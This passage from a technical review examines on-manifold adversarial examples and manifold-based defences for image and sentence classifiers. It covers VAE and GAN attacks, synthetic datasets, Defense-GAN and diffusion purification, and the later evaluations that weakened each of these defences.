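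Dia and colleagues also report that PGD reached 91.6% against the certified network at the same limit, which supports this reading. If the limit allows every image, some allowed image always receives a wrong label, as long as the network ever uses more than one label. PGD's failures on the remaining 8.4% would then come from its search getting stuck, and the gap between 97.6% and 91.6% would reflect the difference between two optimisers and almost nothing about the defence. Kariyappa and Dia also left out the 91.6%, but kept the 97.6% and the limit of 1.2.

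### Inside or outside the 0.3 ball?

Dia and colleagues use the l2 norm to measure the distance limit of 0.3 for the adversarially trained networks. Kariyappa and Dia prove that the largest change to any pixel can never exceed the l2 distance, so an image within this limit also lies inside the l-infinity ball of radius 0.3, the region that the MNIST network's training was meant to cover. If the images stayed within the limit, a 97.2% success rate would leave that network with a robust accuracy of about 3% and refute any claim that it was robust.

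It would also mean that the attack needed only a tiny part of the ball, which contains changes with an l2 size of up to 8.4. An l2 limit of 0.3 allows a typical change of 0.3/√784 per pixel, or about 1% of the black-to-white range. To stay within that limit, a decoder would have to reproduce every stroke almost perfectly before the attack changed anything. But Dia and colleagues note that VAEs often produce images of limited quality, and they mention artefacts on their adversarial digits.

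The researchers also describe the limit inconsistently. The final 2019 version calls the attack "restricted" and places its images within ε_attack of the originals, but later attributes its success to an "unrestricted" search region. Kariyappa and Dia changed that phrase to "bounded search regions", although their loss penalises distance without capping it. Neither paper reports the measured distances or PGD's success rate against the same ResNets. Without these figures, the 97.2% could mean that the images lay outside the ball, that the network was never robust inside it, or that the attack found weaknesses PGD had missed. The first two explanations seem more likely.

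The colour datasets leave even more room for doubt, because 0.3 is almost ten times the usual radius of 8/255. The networks nevertheless had clean accuracies above 96.3%. Dia and colleagues give no PGD success rate for SVHN or CelebA, so readers cannot tell whether those networks resisted any attack at that radius.

Dia and colleagues also made images for both certified networks with a limit of 0.1, the certified radius, and wrote that their "manual success rates" exceeded the certified rates. Wong and Kolter's cap of 5.8% holds whether an attacker changes pixels or codes, so a higher rate over the whole test set would mean that some images were outside that radius or that the certificate was wrong.

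The "manual success rate", however, is the share of favourable answers that people gave about a chosen group of 50 images. Like Song and colleagues' figures, it is not a rate over the test set. The certificate allows for up to 580 vulnerable test digits, so 50 genuine examples could exist without contradicting it.

Kariyappa and Dia changed the encoders and the loss but report these same four success rates to the decimal, which suggests that they carried the rates over rather than measuring them again. They also list CIFAR-10 among the datasets they attacked but give no result for it. No independent group appears to have published a replication.

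### A perfect score for realism

To test whether the images looked right, Dia and colleagues picked 50 MNIST images, five of each digit, and made an adversarial version of each. They showed ten people the originals, clean reconstructions and adversarial versions, and asked three yes-or-no questions: whether the adversarial examples were semantically sound, whether the originals were similar to them, and whether anything visible in the images supported the classifier's wrong answer.

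Every answer favoured the new attack. The same people also judged images from PGD, Song and colleagues' GAN search, and Zhao and colleagues' search, which starts from a real input and looks for nearby codes in a GAN.

| Attack on adversarially trained MNIST networks | Sound | Similar to the original | No visible cue for the wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dia and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
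| Zhao and colleagues | 97.8% | 89.7% | 94.6% |
| Song and colleagues | 85.9% | 79.3% | 71.8% |
| PGD | 76.7% | 66.8% | 42.7% |

The digits made for the two certified networks also scored 100% on all three questions, as did 50 CelebA faces. SVHN images scored 95% for soundness and 97% for similarity, with a note that some images, including originals, were too blurry to judge. Kariyappa and Dia also report 100% throughout in a study with 100 digits. Their scores for the rival attacks differ from the earlier ones by at most 1.5 percentage points.

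If the 50 digits were a random sample, a perfect score would still be compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 6%, at 95% confidence. With 100 digits, the upper limit is about 3%. So even a small study can rule out frequent failures if the sample is random and the answers are reliable.

The answers are harder to accept. If ten people each answered three questions about 50 digits for each of three networks, they gave 4,500 answers without once disagreeing. When Song and colleagues asked five workers to label each generated image, all five agreed on only about half of the images. People misread real handwriting and click carelessly, so a perfect score may mean that the questions were easy, or that a step such as majority voting removed disagreement. Dia and colleagues don't say how they combined the answers, who the ten people were, or whether those people knew which attack had produced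 which image.

The rival score of 85.9% also can't come from ten people judging 50 images, because that would give 500 answers, and 85.9% of 500 is 429.5. The rival sets must have had a different size or some missing answers, but the paper doesn't give their sizes.

Dia and colleagues also measured label validity only indirectly. Their subjects saw the original digit before judging whether the altered version was sound and similar, so they already knew which digit to expect, and an ambiguous 4 looks more like a 4 beside its original. Song and colleagues' workers had to name the digit without seeing an original. Dia and colleagues' question about visible cues came closest to testing the label, but subjects could answer it without identifying the digit.

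Dia and colleagues decided against an automatic measure, arguing that a fair comparison using FID "seems unachievable" because Song and colleagues' images may differ completely from any original and Zhao and colleagues did not attack certified networks. Neither reason prevents the calculation, since FID compares whole sets of images, not pairs, and is calculated the same way whichever classifier was attacked. The missing originals are a bigger problem for the human study, which asked whether Song and colleagues' images resembled originals that they never had. A sound reason to distrust FID on handwritten digits is that its features come from a network trained on photographs, but Dia and colleagues do not mention this.

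### Sentences

The text experiments use SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs, each with a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels: "entailment" if the premise implies the hypothesis, "contradiction" if they conflict, and "neutral" if neither holds. Dia and colleagues left the premise alone and changed the hypothesis by altering its latent code. They limited hypotheses to ten words and a vocabulary of about 11,000. Of the three decoders they tried, a convolutional network produced the most meaningful sentences.

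The text attack targeted an ordinary classifier with 89.42% test accuracy and no defence, so the paper's text results give no evidence about whether the attack evades defences.

Distance is also a less natural limit for text than for images. A small change to the code often leaves the sentence unchanged because the decoder still outputs the same words, while a large change can produce nonsense. Dia and colleagues add that a more accurate decoder makes the task harder because it tends to return the original sentence. They suggest that better results would need a large language model such as GPT, which they lacked the resources to train.

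In one of their successful attacks, the premise is "Three dogs are searching for something outside." The original hypothesis, "There are four dogs", contradicts it. The attack changed "four" to "five", and the classifier switched its answer to neutral. The correct label is still contradiction, because five dogs conflict with three just as four do. The new hypothesis has a different meaning, but the label depends only on how the hypothesis relates to the premise.

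Another example comes from the researchers' list of outputs that their method wrongly counted as adversarial. The premise is "A skier" and the hypothesis is "Someone is skiing", labelled entailment. The attack changed the hypothesis to "Man is skiing", and the classifier predicted neutral. The skier could be a woman, so the change made neutral the correct label.

Other examples are harder to sort into successes and failures. The same list of failures includes a pair in which "children" became "kids" and the classifier's label changed from entailment to neutral. Most readers would say that nothing relevant had changed, so the pair would count as a success by the researchers' own definition. One of the successes they showcase has a man running down "a ladder alley", which is not a natural phrase.

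For the human study, Dia and colleagues selected 20 pairs by hand. The judges found 83.7% of the adversarial hypotheses sound but only 60.4% similar in meaning to the originals. For sentences from Zhao and colleagues' method, made for a different classifier of nearly equal accuracy, the figures were 79.6% and 56.3%. The lead of about four points is no evidence that either method is better, because each side had only 20 pairs and the people who built one of the attacks selected them.

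Kariyappa and Dia enlarged the study to 100 hand-selected pairs and found much the same, with 82.9% sound and 61.2% similar. They also drew 100 pairs at random, of which 60.3% were both adversarial and sound, compared with 53.7% for Zhao and colleagues' method. This is the most informative number in either paper's text results, because nobody had removed the failures first. About four in ten outputs were not adversarial or not sound, so an attacker using their method would still need a person to read the results.

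### A black-box search guided by an autoencoder

Liu, Khalil and colleagues (2020), in *ManiGen*, also learned a manifold from the training data, but their attack needs to know only whether the classifier's answer is right or wrong. They trained an autoencoder, a network that compresses an image and reconstructs it, and wrote AE(x) for its reconstruction of x. The attack then looks for a change d that minimises

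‖d‖₂ − c · ‖AE(x + d) − AE(x)‖₂

with c as a weight. The change should be small to the eye but should move the reconstruction as far as possible. Liu and colleagues assume that an image close to the original in "visual space" and far from it in "semantic space" will fool a classifier. The classifier plays no part in choosing the direction of the search, which explains why the attack needs so little access.

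Liu and colleagues describe ManiGen as searching along the manifold, but nothing in the formula keeps the perturbed image x + d on it. It is a pixel attack that takes its direction from a model of the manifold. The published digits contain extra white and dark noise pixels, which Liu and colleagues acknowledge. They judged from their own inspection that people could still recognise the images, but ran no human study.

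They attacked 384 images each from MNIST, CIFAR-10 and STL-10, a set of larger colour photographs. For comparison they used Carlini and Wagner's white-box attack, which seeks the smallest l2 change that fools a classifier. They made all the examples against an undefended classifier and passed them to two defended ones. One used MagNet, which rejects suspicious inputs or cleans them with an autoencoder, and the other used adversarial training. The figures below are accuracies, so lower figures mean a more successful attack. A rejected adversarial image counts as a correct answer.

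| Data | Images | Undefended | MagNet | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Original | 99.7% | 98.1% | 98.4% |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 100% | 99.5% |
| | ManiGen | 0% | 97.5% | 64.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Original | 89.5% | 81.5% | 86.2% |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 54.7% | 88.5% |
| | ManiGen | 0% | 46.9% | 73.0% |
| STL-10 | Original | 87.7% | 48.9% | 81.7% |
| | Carlini and Wagner | 0% | 51.5% | 62.0% |
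| | ManiGen | 1.5% | 37.0% | 58.5% |

ManiGen lowered accuracy more than the comparison attack in every defended case, but the size of the effect varied widely. On MNIST, MagNet handled the ManiGen images almost as well as it handled the originals. On STL-10, MagNet already failed on half of the originals, so it was hardly a working defence. ManiGen's clearest success was against adversarial training on MNIST, where accuracy fell from 98.4% to 64.5%. On STL-10, the gap between the two attacks on the adversarially trained network was about 13 images.

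Carlini and Wagner's attack would have been much stronger with access to the defended networks. It looks for a change barely large enough to fool the classifier it attacks, and such a change can easily fail on another classifier. ManiGen often made larger and more visible changes, which may be enough to explain why more of its examples transferred. Liu and colleagues do not report the size of the changes for either attack, so we cannot tell from their results how much of ManiGen's advantage came from the learned manifold and how much from larger perturbations.

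The adversarially trained networks were also weaker defences than those in the PGD experiments. Liu and colleagues cite an older training method by Kurakin and colleagues. Zheng and colleagues describe that method as using a fast single-step attack and as vulnerable to attacks with several steps. As with Dia and colleagues' attack, no other group appears to have published a replication.

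## Experiments where the manifold is known exactly

Researchers can only approximate the manifold of handwritten digits, and they have to rely on people or a generative model for the correct label of an altered image. Synthetic data avoid both problems because a program makes every input by a known rule, so researchers can compute the correct label of any new input and its distance from the nearest input that the rule could produce.

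### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) used a very simple dataset in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (first titled *Adversarial Spheres*). Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half the points lie on a sphere of radius 1 and half on a sphere of radius 1.3 with the same centre, and the classifier has to tell which sphere a point came from. The two spheres are the manifold, and a point's distance from the centre determines its label.

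Their attack is PGD with a different projection. After each step, it rescales the point to its original distance from the centre, so the point stays on its sphere and keeps its true label. The attack stops at the first error it finds.

The researchers trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points and tested it on 20 million new ones. It made no mistakes on the test points, but the attack still found errors on the spheres. From a random point on the inner sphere, the nearest error was on average 0.18 away. For comparison, the two closest of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. When the spheres had 90 dimensions or fewer, the attack found no errors.

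A simpler network shows how a classifier can be so accurate and still have errors close to most points. It assigns a point to the outer sphere if

α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² > 1

where the z's are the point's coordinates after a rotation and the α's are learned weights. The network is perfect only if every weight lies between 1/1.3², about 0.59, and 1. Suppose that α₁ is 1.2. The point (1, 0, …, 0) lies on the inner sphere but scores 1.2, so the network gets it wrong. A random point spreads its length over all 500 coordinates, so its score is close to the average weight, and the bad weights do no harm. An attacker can move the point towards an axis with a bad weight.

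After training on a million points, this network also made no errors on 20 million test points, although well over half of its weights were outside the permitted range (the paper gives the number as both 325 and 394). With 50 million training points, every weight was inside the range and no adversarial examples remained. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) describes another robust classifier for the same data, so errors on this manifold are avoidable.

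### From error rate to distance

Gilmer and colleagues also proved a limit that applies to any classifier of these spheres. If it misclassifies a share e of the inner sphere, the average distance from a random point to the nearest error is at most of the order of

Φ⁻¹(1 − e) / √n

Here n is the number of dimensions, and Φ⁻¹(1 − e) is the number of standard deviations above the mean beyond which a share e of a bell curve lies. With n = 500, an error rate of 1% gives 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. An error rate of one in a million gives about 0.21, so reducing the error rate ten-thousandfold only roughly doubles the distance.

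The proof uses the fact that a given amount of error is farthest from the rest of a sphere when it forms a single round cap. But in high dimensions, nearly all of a sphere's surface lies close to its equator, whichever direction is taken as north. A cap that holds 1% of the surface of the 500-dimensional sphere must therefore reach down to about 0.10 above the equator, which puts it near most other points.

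Gilmer and colleagues trained 60 networks of three designs and found that their distances came close to this limit. *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2018) gives a version with explicit constants, in which the average distance along a sphere of radius r is at most

r · ( √(2 log(1/e)) + √(π/2) ) / √(n − 1)

For the inner sphere and an error rate of one in ten million, this comes to 0.31.

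The limit does not carry over to real images, which do not fill a sphere evenly. Gilmer and colleagues checked this on MNIST by constructing an artificial set of errors that covers 1% of the digits but lies an average of 6.59 away in l2 distance. An ordinary network with a 0.7% error rate had errors at an average distance of 1.3, so it was far less robust than its error rate allowed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, likewise judges that the sphere result probably does not explain practical adversarial examples by itself. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) recounts other theorems showing that adversarial examples are unavoidable for imperfect classifiers when the data are spread out enough, but avoidable when each class occupies a sufficiently small region.

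### Letters drawn by a program

Stutz and colleagues ran a similar test on data that people can read. Their FONTS dataset contains the letters A to J in 1,000 typefaces. A program randomly shifts, shears and resizes each letter, rotates it by a random angle of up to a quarter turn either way, and draws it as a 28-by-28 image. The program is an exact decoder from settings to pixels. It is also differentiable, so an attacker can compute how the classifier's loss changes with the settings and adjust those instead of the pixels.

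No exact decoder exists for the other three datasets, which are EMNIST (handwritten characters), Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CelebA. For these, the researchers trained a separate VAE-GAN for each class. A VAE-GAN is a variational autoencoder with a GAN's discriminator added to make the images look more real. Attacks on these learned manifolds had to stay within the limit of 0.3 and also keep every entry of the code between −2 and 2, the range where most codes fall.

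On FONTS the attack can't change which letter the program draws, and this nearly guarantees that the original label stays valid. There are exceptions because the dataset contains both H's on their sides and I's with serifs, which look much alike.

Stutz and colleagues first examined where ordinary pixel attacks end up relative to the manifold. For 4,377 successful attacks on FONTS, they searched the settings of the program that draws the images for the closest image it could produce. This was almost always the original image, so the shortest way back to the manifold was to undo the attack. The attack had therefore left the manifold at nearly a right angle. They found the same result on EMNIST, where they approximated the manifold around each image using its 50 nearest neighbours. They explain that a well-trained classifier's loss is low and almost constant along the manifold, so the steepest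 way to raise it leads off the manifold.

The right angle is less informative than it seems, because random noise would leave the manifold almost as steeply. The program has six settings for position and shape, an image has 784 pixels, and a random direction among 784 dimensions makes an angle of about 85 degrees with a six-dimensional surface. The measurement still shows that pixel attacks rarely move along the manifold. Adversarial training on such attacks therefore gives a classifier little training on the changes an on-manifold attack makes.

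A classifier can be as accurate as possible without being weak off the manifold. Javanmard and Mehrabi (2022), in *Adversarial robustness for latent models*, studied simple two-class problems in which a few hidden variables determine a much longer input. They cite estimates that MNIST digits have about 14 such dimensions and CIFAR-10 photographs about 35. The most accurate classifier possible first infers the hidden variables and then uses them to choose a class. As the mapping from hidden variables to inputs stretches distances more, a fixed change to the input has less effect on that choice, and in the limit the classifier is also as robust as possible. This result applies only to the ideal classifier, and they also construct one that stays vulnerable on the same kind of data.

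### On-manifold errors and test error

Adversarial examples on the manifold also exist, though Stutz and colleagues found them "significantly harder to obtain" than ordinary ones. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (2026) cites their existence as the reason leaving the manifold cannot fully explain adversarial examples.

Stutz and colleagues trained networks on between 250 and 40,000 images and attacked each network. As the training set grew, the test error and the success rate of on-manifold attacks fell together. The link was clearest on FONTS and EMNIST and weaker on Fashion-MNIST, where the researchers say the VAE-GANs' images were not close enough to real mistakes. The success rate of pixel attacks hardly changed with test error, and for plain fully connected networks it stayed close to 100%.

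Training on on-manifold attacks lowered the test error, most of all on FONTS with few training images, as one would expect if the attack finds the same kind of mistake that a test set does. The benefit depended on valid labels. When a single VAE-GAN covered all classes, the attack turned some characters into other characters, even with the limit cut from 0.3 to 0.1, and training on those images slightly raised the test error.

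Adversarial training against pixel attacks tended to raise test error on FONTS and Fashion-MNIST. On FONTS, it needed roughly twice as much data to match the accuracy of normal training. If on-manifold errors follow test error, this defence should leave their number unchanged or raise it slightly, unless the network is also trained on more data. That would help explain why, in some of the re-runs, Song and colleagues' GAN search worked about as well against adversarially trained networks as against normally trained ones.

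### Curves that cross themselves

*When adversarial examples are excusable* (Kindermans and Staats, 2022) objects to both designs. People can't look at a point in 500 dimensions, so no change to it counts as imperceptible. Both earlier studies also treat the classes as separate manifolds, although a handwritten 1 and 7 can look identical. Kindermans and Staats wanted data in which the classes meet, so that they could tell a blatant mistake from a borderline one.

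Each image in the Squiggles dataset shows a curve, and the classifier decides whether the curve crosses itself. In the main version, each image has a code of 1,200 random numbers, which set the size, frequency and phase of 300 waves that add up to the curve. A program computes 100 points along the curve, checks whether the line through them crosses itself, and draws it as a 60-by-60 image. Since a small change to the code can pull a loop apart, the distance from a code to the nearest one with a different label measures how hard the image is.

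The researchers trained a ResNet on 66 million images without repeating any. They then attacked it with PGD, first on the pixels with an l2 limit of 0.15, and then on the code. After each attack on the code, they recomputed the true label. They also trained a second network with random noise added to every pixel. The noise was typically 32 times as large as the pixel attack, so attacked images fell well within the range of images this network had trained on.

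| Training | Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 98.75% |
| Ordinary | Pixels | 12.86% |
| Ordinary | Latent code | 94.8% |
| With pixel noise | Pixels | 92.84% |

Confining the attack to the manifold reduced the errors from about 87% of images to about 5%, and training with noise instead reduced them to about 7%. Kindermans and Staats conclude that most ordinary adversarial examples on these data depend on leaving the manifold.

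The 94.8% accuracy probably overstates the classifier's robustness. It comes from the most damaging of nine attack sizes, and accuracy rose again at larger limits. A perfect search would find at least as many errors at a larger limit, since a larger ball contains every smaller one. PGD searched for points that raised the loss on the original label, but at larger limits it often changed the true label too, which made the classifier's new answer correct. A search that held the true label fixed might find more errors.

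The remaining mistakes were mostly on hard images. About 6% of ordinary images lay within the smallest measured distance (0.01875) of a change of label, compared with 53% of the images the classifier got wrong without any attack. The errors from attacks on the code fell between these groups. Kindermans and Staats call such mistakes excusable because the change of label is hard to see. They based this judgement on sample images, not a human study. Some of the errors were still relatively far from any change of label.

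At 120 by 120 pixels, clean accuracy rose to 99.59%, and the strongest attack on the code lowered it only to 98.62%. But pixel attacks became more effective. The accuracy of the network trained with noise fell to 88.52% when the researchers doubled the l2 limit to keep the change per pixel the same. They do not expect noise training to scale indefinitely, and they think classifiers trained on a larger and cleaner version of ImageNet would still have adversarial examples.

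### Ordinary mistakes, found by search

Stutz and colleagues conclude that robustness on the manifold "is essentially generalization", meaning accuracy on new data. An on-manifold adversarial example could have turned up in the test set. On this view, the attack finds an ordinary mistake that random sampling happened to miss, and the usual remedy applies, which is more data and better training. The falling curves on FONTS support this, as does the small number of on-manifold errors that Kindermans and Staats found after training on 66 million images.

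But test error is the chance that the classifier gets one random input wrong, while an attack succeeds if the classifier gets any input within the attacker's reach wrong. Suppose that 1% of inputs are errors, scattered at random, and that an attacker can try 100 independent variations of an image. The chance of finding at least one error is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. Both rates fall as the classifier improves, but attack success can remain high long after test error looks negligible.

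For security, the second number matters more, because a classifier that errs once in ten million random inputs might run for years without a visible mistake, yet on the spheres an attacker could produce an error from a typical starting point. Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, separates whether errors exist on the manifold from whether an attacker can reach them. Reaching them can be much harder without access to the target network. When Stutz and colleagues made their examples on one network and tried them on another, success rates on EMNIST and Fashion-MNIST sometimes dropped from 80% or more to 10% or less.

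Recent theory shows how one flaw can produce both few test errors and many successful attacks. Vilucchio, Zdeborová and Loureiro (2025), in *On the Existence of Consistent Adversarial Attacks in High-Dimensional Linear Classification*, assume that the true label of x depends only on the sign of w·x, and that a classifier has learned slightly different weights ŵ. Let ŵ⊥ be the part of ŵ at right angles to w. Moving x along ŵ⊥ changes the classifier's score but leaves the true one exactly as it was. An attack of l2 size ε can reverse the classifier's answer in this way if and only if

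ε ‖ŵ⊥‖ ≥ |ŵ·x|

If inputs are Gaussian with 10,000 entries and a length of about 1, and ŵ points 8 degrees away from w, the classifier mislabels about 4.5% of random inputs. A change of length 0.1 can reverse its answer on about 84% of them without changing the true label. The misalignment causes both the mislabelling and the vulnerability to small changes, which fits the view that these adversarial examples are generalisation errors. More training data reduces the misalignment, but in Vilucchio and colleagues' model, a finite amount of data per dimension never removes it completely, even for the best possible learner. They therefore call the attacks statistically irreducible, and they regard them as a genuine failure of the classifier.

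An on-manifold error is more excusable the closer it lies to a real change of label. Most of the errors on the squiggles lie close to one, but none on the spheres do, because no point on either sphere is ambiguous. Nobody can compute this distance for natural images, and human labels are the nearest substitute. Judged by human labels, certified classifiers were plainly wrong about most of the digits that Song and colleagues made to fool them, though the workers who labelled the digits disagreed often enough that some may have been hard for people too.

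## Defences built on a learned manifold

Stutz and colleagues found that pixel attacks move inputs off the manifold at nearly a right angle. A defender with a generative model could therefore try purification, which moves each input back onto the manifold before classifying it. Purification works only if the classifier makes few mistakes on the manifold, and on-manifold attacks exploit those mistakes. The defender could also train the classifier on both pixel attacks and attacks made by changing the generator's latent code.

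### Replacing an image with one a GAN can make

*Defense-GAN* (Samangouei, Kabkab and Chellappa, 2018) puts a GAN trained on unaltered images in front of an ordinary classifier. To classify an image x, the defence searches for the code z that minimises ‖G(z) − x‖₂². It starts from 10 random codes, takes 200 gradient steps from each, and passes the closest G(z) to the classifier. Because the GAN has learned to generate only ordinary digits, its output should not reproduce the attacker's noise. However, Samangouei and colleagues found that a long search begins to reproduce some of it.

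Under attack by three methods, including Carlini and Wagner's, four MNIST classifiers kept between 1.7% and 33.1% accuracy without the defence and between 91.6% and 98.9% with it. The researchers partly credited the defence's 200-step search, because an attacker who wants the gradient of the whole system has to work backwards through every step.

Carlini and Wagner's attack has no fixed limit on distance, so a failure means that its search got stuck. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, argued that an attack that fails because of unusable gradients is little evidence of robustness. They found such gradients in seven of the nine defences they examined from one 2018 conference.

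The first of two attacks on Defense-GAN searched the GAN's codes for an image G(z) that lay close to a test digit and fooled the classifier. The search always succeeded, at an average l2 distance of about 2.1, compared with 1.45 for an attack on the undefended classifier. But these examples did not fool the full system, because Defense-GAN's projection is imperfect. A perfect projection would return G(z) unchanged, and the classifier would get it wrong, whereas Defense-GAN often settled on a slightly different image that the classifier got right.

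For the second attack, they ran the projection as usual but computed the gradient as if it had returned its input unchanged. This shortcut, called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), reduced accuracy to 55%. Some of the remaining accuracy may therefore have come from the projection's errors, which a better GAN or a longer search would reduce.

### Codes that survive the projection

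Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues (2019), in *The Robust Manifold Defense*, closed this gap by building the projection's errors into the search. For a test digit x with label y, they looked for the code z that maximises

average over τ of m( G(z) + σ · τ/‖τ‖ ), subject to ‖G(z) − x‖₂ / 784 ≤ 0.0051

Here m is the classifier's highest score for a wrong digit minus its score for y, τ is random noise, and σ sets the length of the noise. Averaging over the noise favours codes where the classifier also misclassifies the surrounding images, so the attack depends less on which nearby image the projection returns.

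The attack reduced Defense-GAN's accuracy on the MNIST test set to 3% under the settings used by Athalye and colleagues, with 20,000 gradient steps per projection. Under the original setting of 200 steps, the projection varied more between runs. Jalal and colleagues tried six values of σ for each image and reduced accuracy to 5%. The projection alone can explain little of this drop, because accuracy stayed above 90% under weaker attacks on the same defence.

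The distance limit is large. A per-pixel figure of 0.0051 corresponds to an l2 norm of about 4.0 over 784 pixels, which is enough to turn 16 pixels from black to white. Jalal and colleagues used a limit of 1.5 when they trained their own robust classifiers. They report no human check of the labels, so some of the attacked images may actually show a different digit. Even so, an attack that used the same distance but ignored the manifold left accuracy at 55%.

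Samangouei and colleagues also proposed rejecting any image that the GAN could not reproduce closely. That test should not stop this attack, because the GAN generated the attacked images and can reproduce them more closely than it can many real digits.

### Adding noise and removing it

Projection onto a GAN is only as good as the GAN, and Samangouei and colleagues warned that a badly trained one would harm accuracy on clean and attacked images alike. Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used a diffusion model instead, a generator that turns noise into an image by removing a little of the noise at a time. Their defence, DiffPure, first adds Gaussian noise ε to the attacked image xₐ:

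x_noisy = √α · xₐ + √(1 − α) · ε

The defence adds noise to the image, uses a diffusion model to remove it, and passes the result to an ordinary classifier. If α is 0.9, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.32. Pixel values in these models usually run from −1 to 1, so an l-infinity attack of 8/255 shifts a pixel by at most about 0.06, a fifth of the noise's standard deviation. Nie and colleagues proved that the distributions of clean and attacked images move closer together as the noise grows. But too much noise erases the object as well as the attack, so they kept the amount small.

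DiffPure works with an existing classifier and needs no attacked images for training. Its reported robust accuracy was up to 5.44 percentage points higher than that of adversarially trained classifiers on CIFAR-10, and up to 7.68 points higher on ImageNet. The reported gains were as high as 36 points against attacks that the adversarially trained classifiers had not seen in training.

The robustness of diffusion-based purification is difficult to measure because an attacker has to work backwards through dozens of denoising steps, and storing them all takes too much memory. Nie and colleagues used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation instead of storing the steps. Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that the resulting attacks were weak and pointed out that the method depends on the accuracy of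 a numerical solver. They replaced the denoising chain with a shorter one that removes the same amount of noise, and computed its gradient directly. Because the defence is random, they averaged the gradient over 20 noise draws at each of 200 PGD steps.

| Attack on DiffPure (CIFAR-10, l-infinity 8/255) | Accuracy left |
|---|---|
| BPDA | 81.45% |
| PGD with adjoint gradients | 74.38% |
| AutoAttack with the shorter chain | 63.60% |
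| PGD with the shorter chain | 46.84% |

Every row uses the same defence and radius, so the differences come from the attack. An adversarially trained network of the same architecture kept 66.01% accuracy under PGD, so DiffPure is about 19 points behind it rather than ahead. On ImageNet at 4/255, DiffPure kept 38.71% and the best of three adversarially trained networks kept 39.11%.

Lee and Kim also placed the purifier in front of a classifier that was already adversarially trained. Accuracy under attack fell from 69.03% without purification to 58.24% with 100 noise steps and 52.97% with 200. This may be because the purifier changes the images enough to undo some of what the classifier learned.

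BPDA works poorly against diffusion purifiers, although it worked against simpler ones. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) traces this to how much each purifier changes a clean image. Blurring or JPEG compression returns nearly the same image, so BPDA can treat the purifier as if it changed nothing and still get a useful gradient. A diffusion purifier makes larger, structured changes even to clean images.

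Later researchers improved the gradients again. *DiffAttack* (2023) splits the denoising chain into segments to save memory and adds a loss term that disturbs the reconstruction at intermediate steps. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) describes how to compute exact gradients for the whole chain by recomputing intermediate steps when needed. *ADBM* (2024) calls the earlier tests, including the one with the shorter chain, insufficient. It reports that as the number of noise steps increases from 100 to 150, diffusion purification's robust accuracy rises from 42.16% to 49.02% and its clean accuracy falls from 92.38% to 87.89%.

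These tests need a lot of computation, which limits their precision. *NADD* (2026) and *AMRM-Pure* (2026), which present newer purifiers, both measure robust accuracy on 512 test images. When accuracy is near 50%, that sample size gives a margin of error of about 4 points either way, so a lead of 2 or 3 points between two purifiers may be chance. *Keep It Real* (2025) describes a PGD attack at 8/255 that took two high-end graphics processors two days to run on about 64 images. On average, the defended classifier still correctly classified 28.1% of the images it had got right before the attack. Its clean accuracy was only 70.7%, so this figure is not comparable with the CIFAR-10 results.

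DiffPure has thus lost its reported lead over adversarial training on CIFAR-10, but it still gives an ordinary classifier considerable protection from lp attacks. On-manifold attacks test it differently, because a purifier is likely to change little in an image that already looks natural. *TARO* (2026) reports that one version of DiffPure had 0.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under DiffBreak, an attack that makes smooth, low-frequency changes and uses LPIPS instead of an lp norm to keep them hard to notice. The result comes from researchers promoting a rival purifier. *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026), a survey, also lists attacks on DiffPure that use a diffusion model to keep the attacked photographs looking natural.

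### A dataset that a generator reproduces exactly

If purification does not remove on-manifold errors, the classifier itself has to learn to avoid them. In *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness*, Lin, Lau and colleagues (2020) tested whether training against pixel attacks achieves this, and whether training against latent attacks also protects against pixel attacks.

A generator copies ordinary photographs imperfectly, which would confuse the comparison, so Lin and colleagues used the copies themselves as their dataset. They chose 69,480 training images and 7,200 test images from ten broad ImageNet classes and trained a StyleGAN, a GAN that generates detailed images, on the training images. For every image in both sets, they then searched for the StyleGAN code that reproduced it most closely, as measured by LPIPS plus the sum of absolute pixel differences. The reconstructions form On-Manifold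 ImageNet. Each one lies exactly on the generator's manifold and has a known code because the StyleGAN generated it.

The manifold is exact, but the labels are less certain. Each reconstruction keeps the original photograph's label, and the researchers report no check that people would still label it that way. The same doubt applies to images whose codes an attacker has shifted. The labels in Stutz and colleagues' FONTS dataset were more certain, because a program drew each letter.

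### Pixel attacks, latent attacks and both

Lin and colleagues trained ResNet-50 classifiers on these images in several ways. Pixel training used PGD with an l-infinity limit of 4/255. Latent training shifted the codes instead, with a limit of 0.02 per entry, and used either one attack step or five. Dual manifold adversarial training used both kinds of attack. If g(wᵢ) is the image with code wᵢ and label yᵢ, it seeks classifier weights θ that minimise

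Σᵢ [ max over ‖d‖∞ ≤ 4/255 of L(θ, g(wᵢ) + d, yᵢ) + max over ‖λ‖∞ ≤ 0.02 of L(θ, g(wᵢ + λ), yᵢ) ]

The first maximum is over changes d to the pixels, and the second is over changes λ to the code. The tests used the same limits as the training, but 50 attack steps. The figures are accuracies on the test reconstructions.

| Training | No attack | Pixel attack | Latent attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 74.72% | 0.00% | 0.26% |
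| Pixel attacks | 73.31% | 38.88% | 7.23% |
| Latent attacks, one step | 80.77% | 0.03% | 20.19% |
| Latent attacks, five steps | 78.10% | 0.25% | 27.53% |
| Both | 77.96% | 37.86% | 20.53% |

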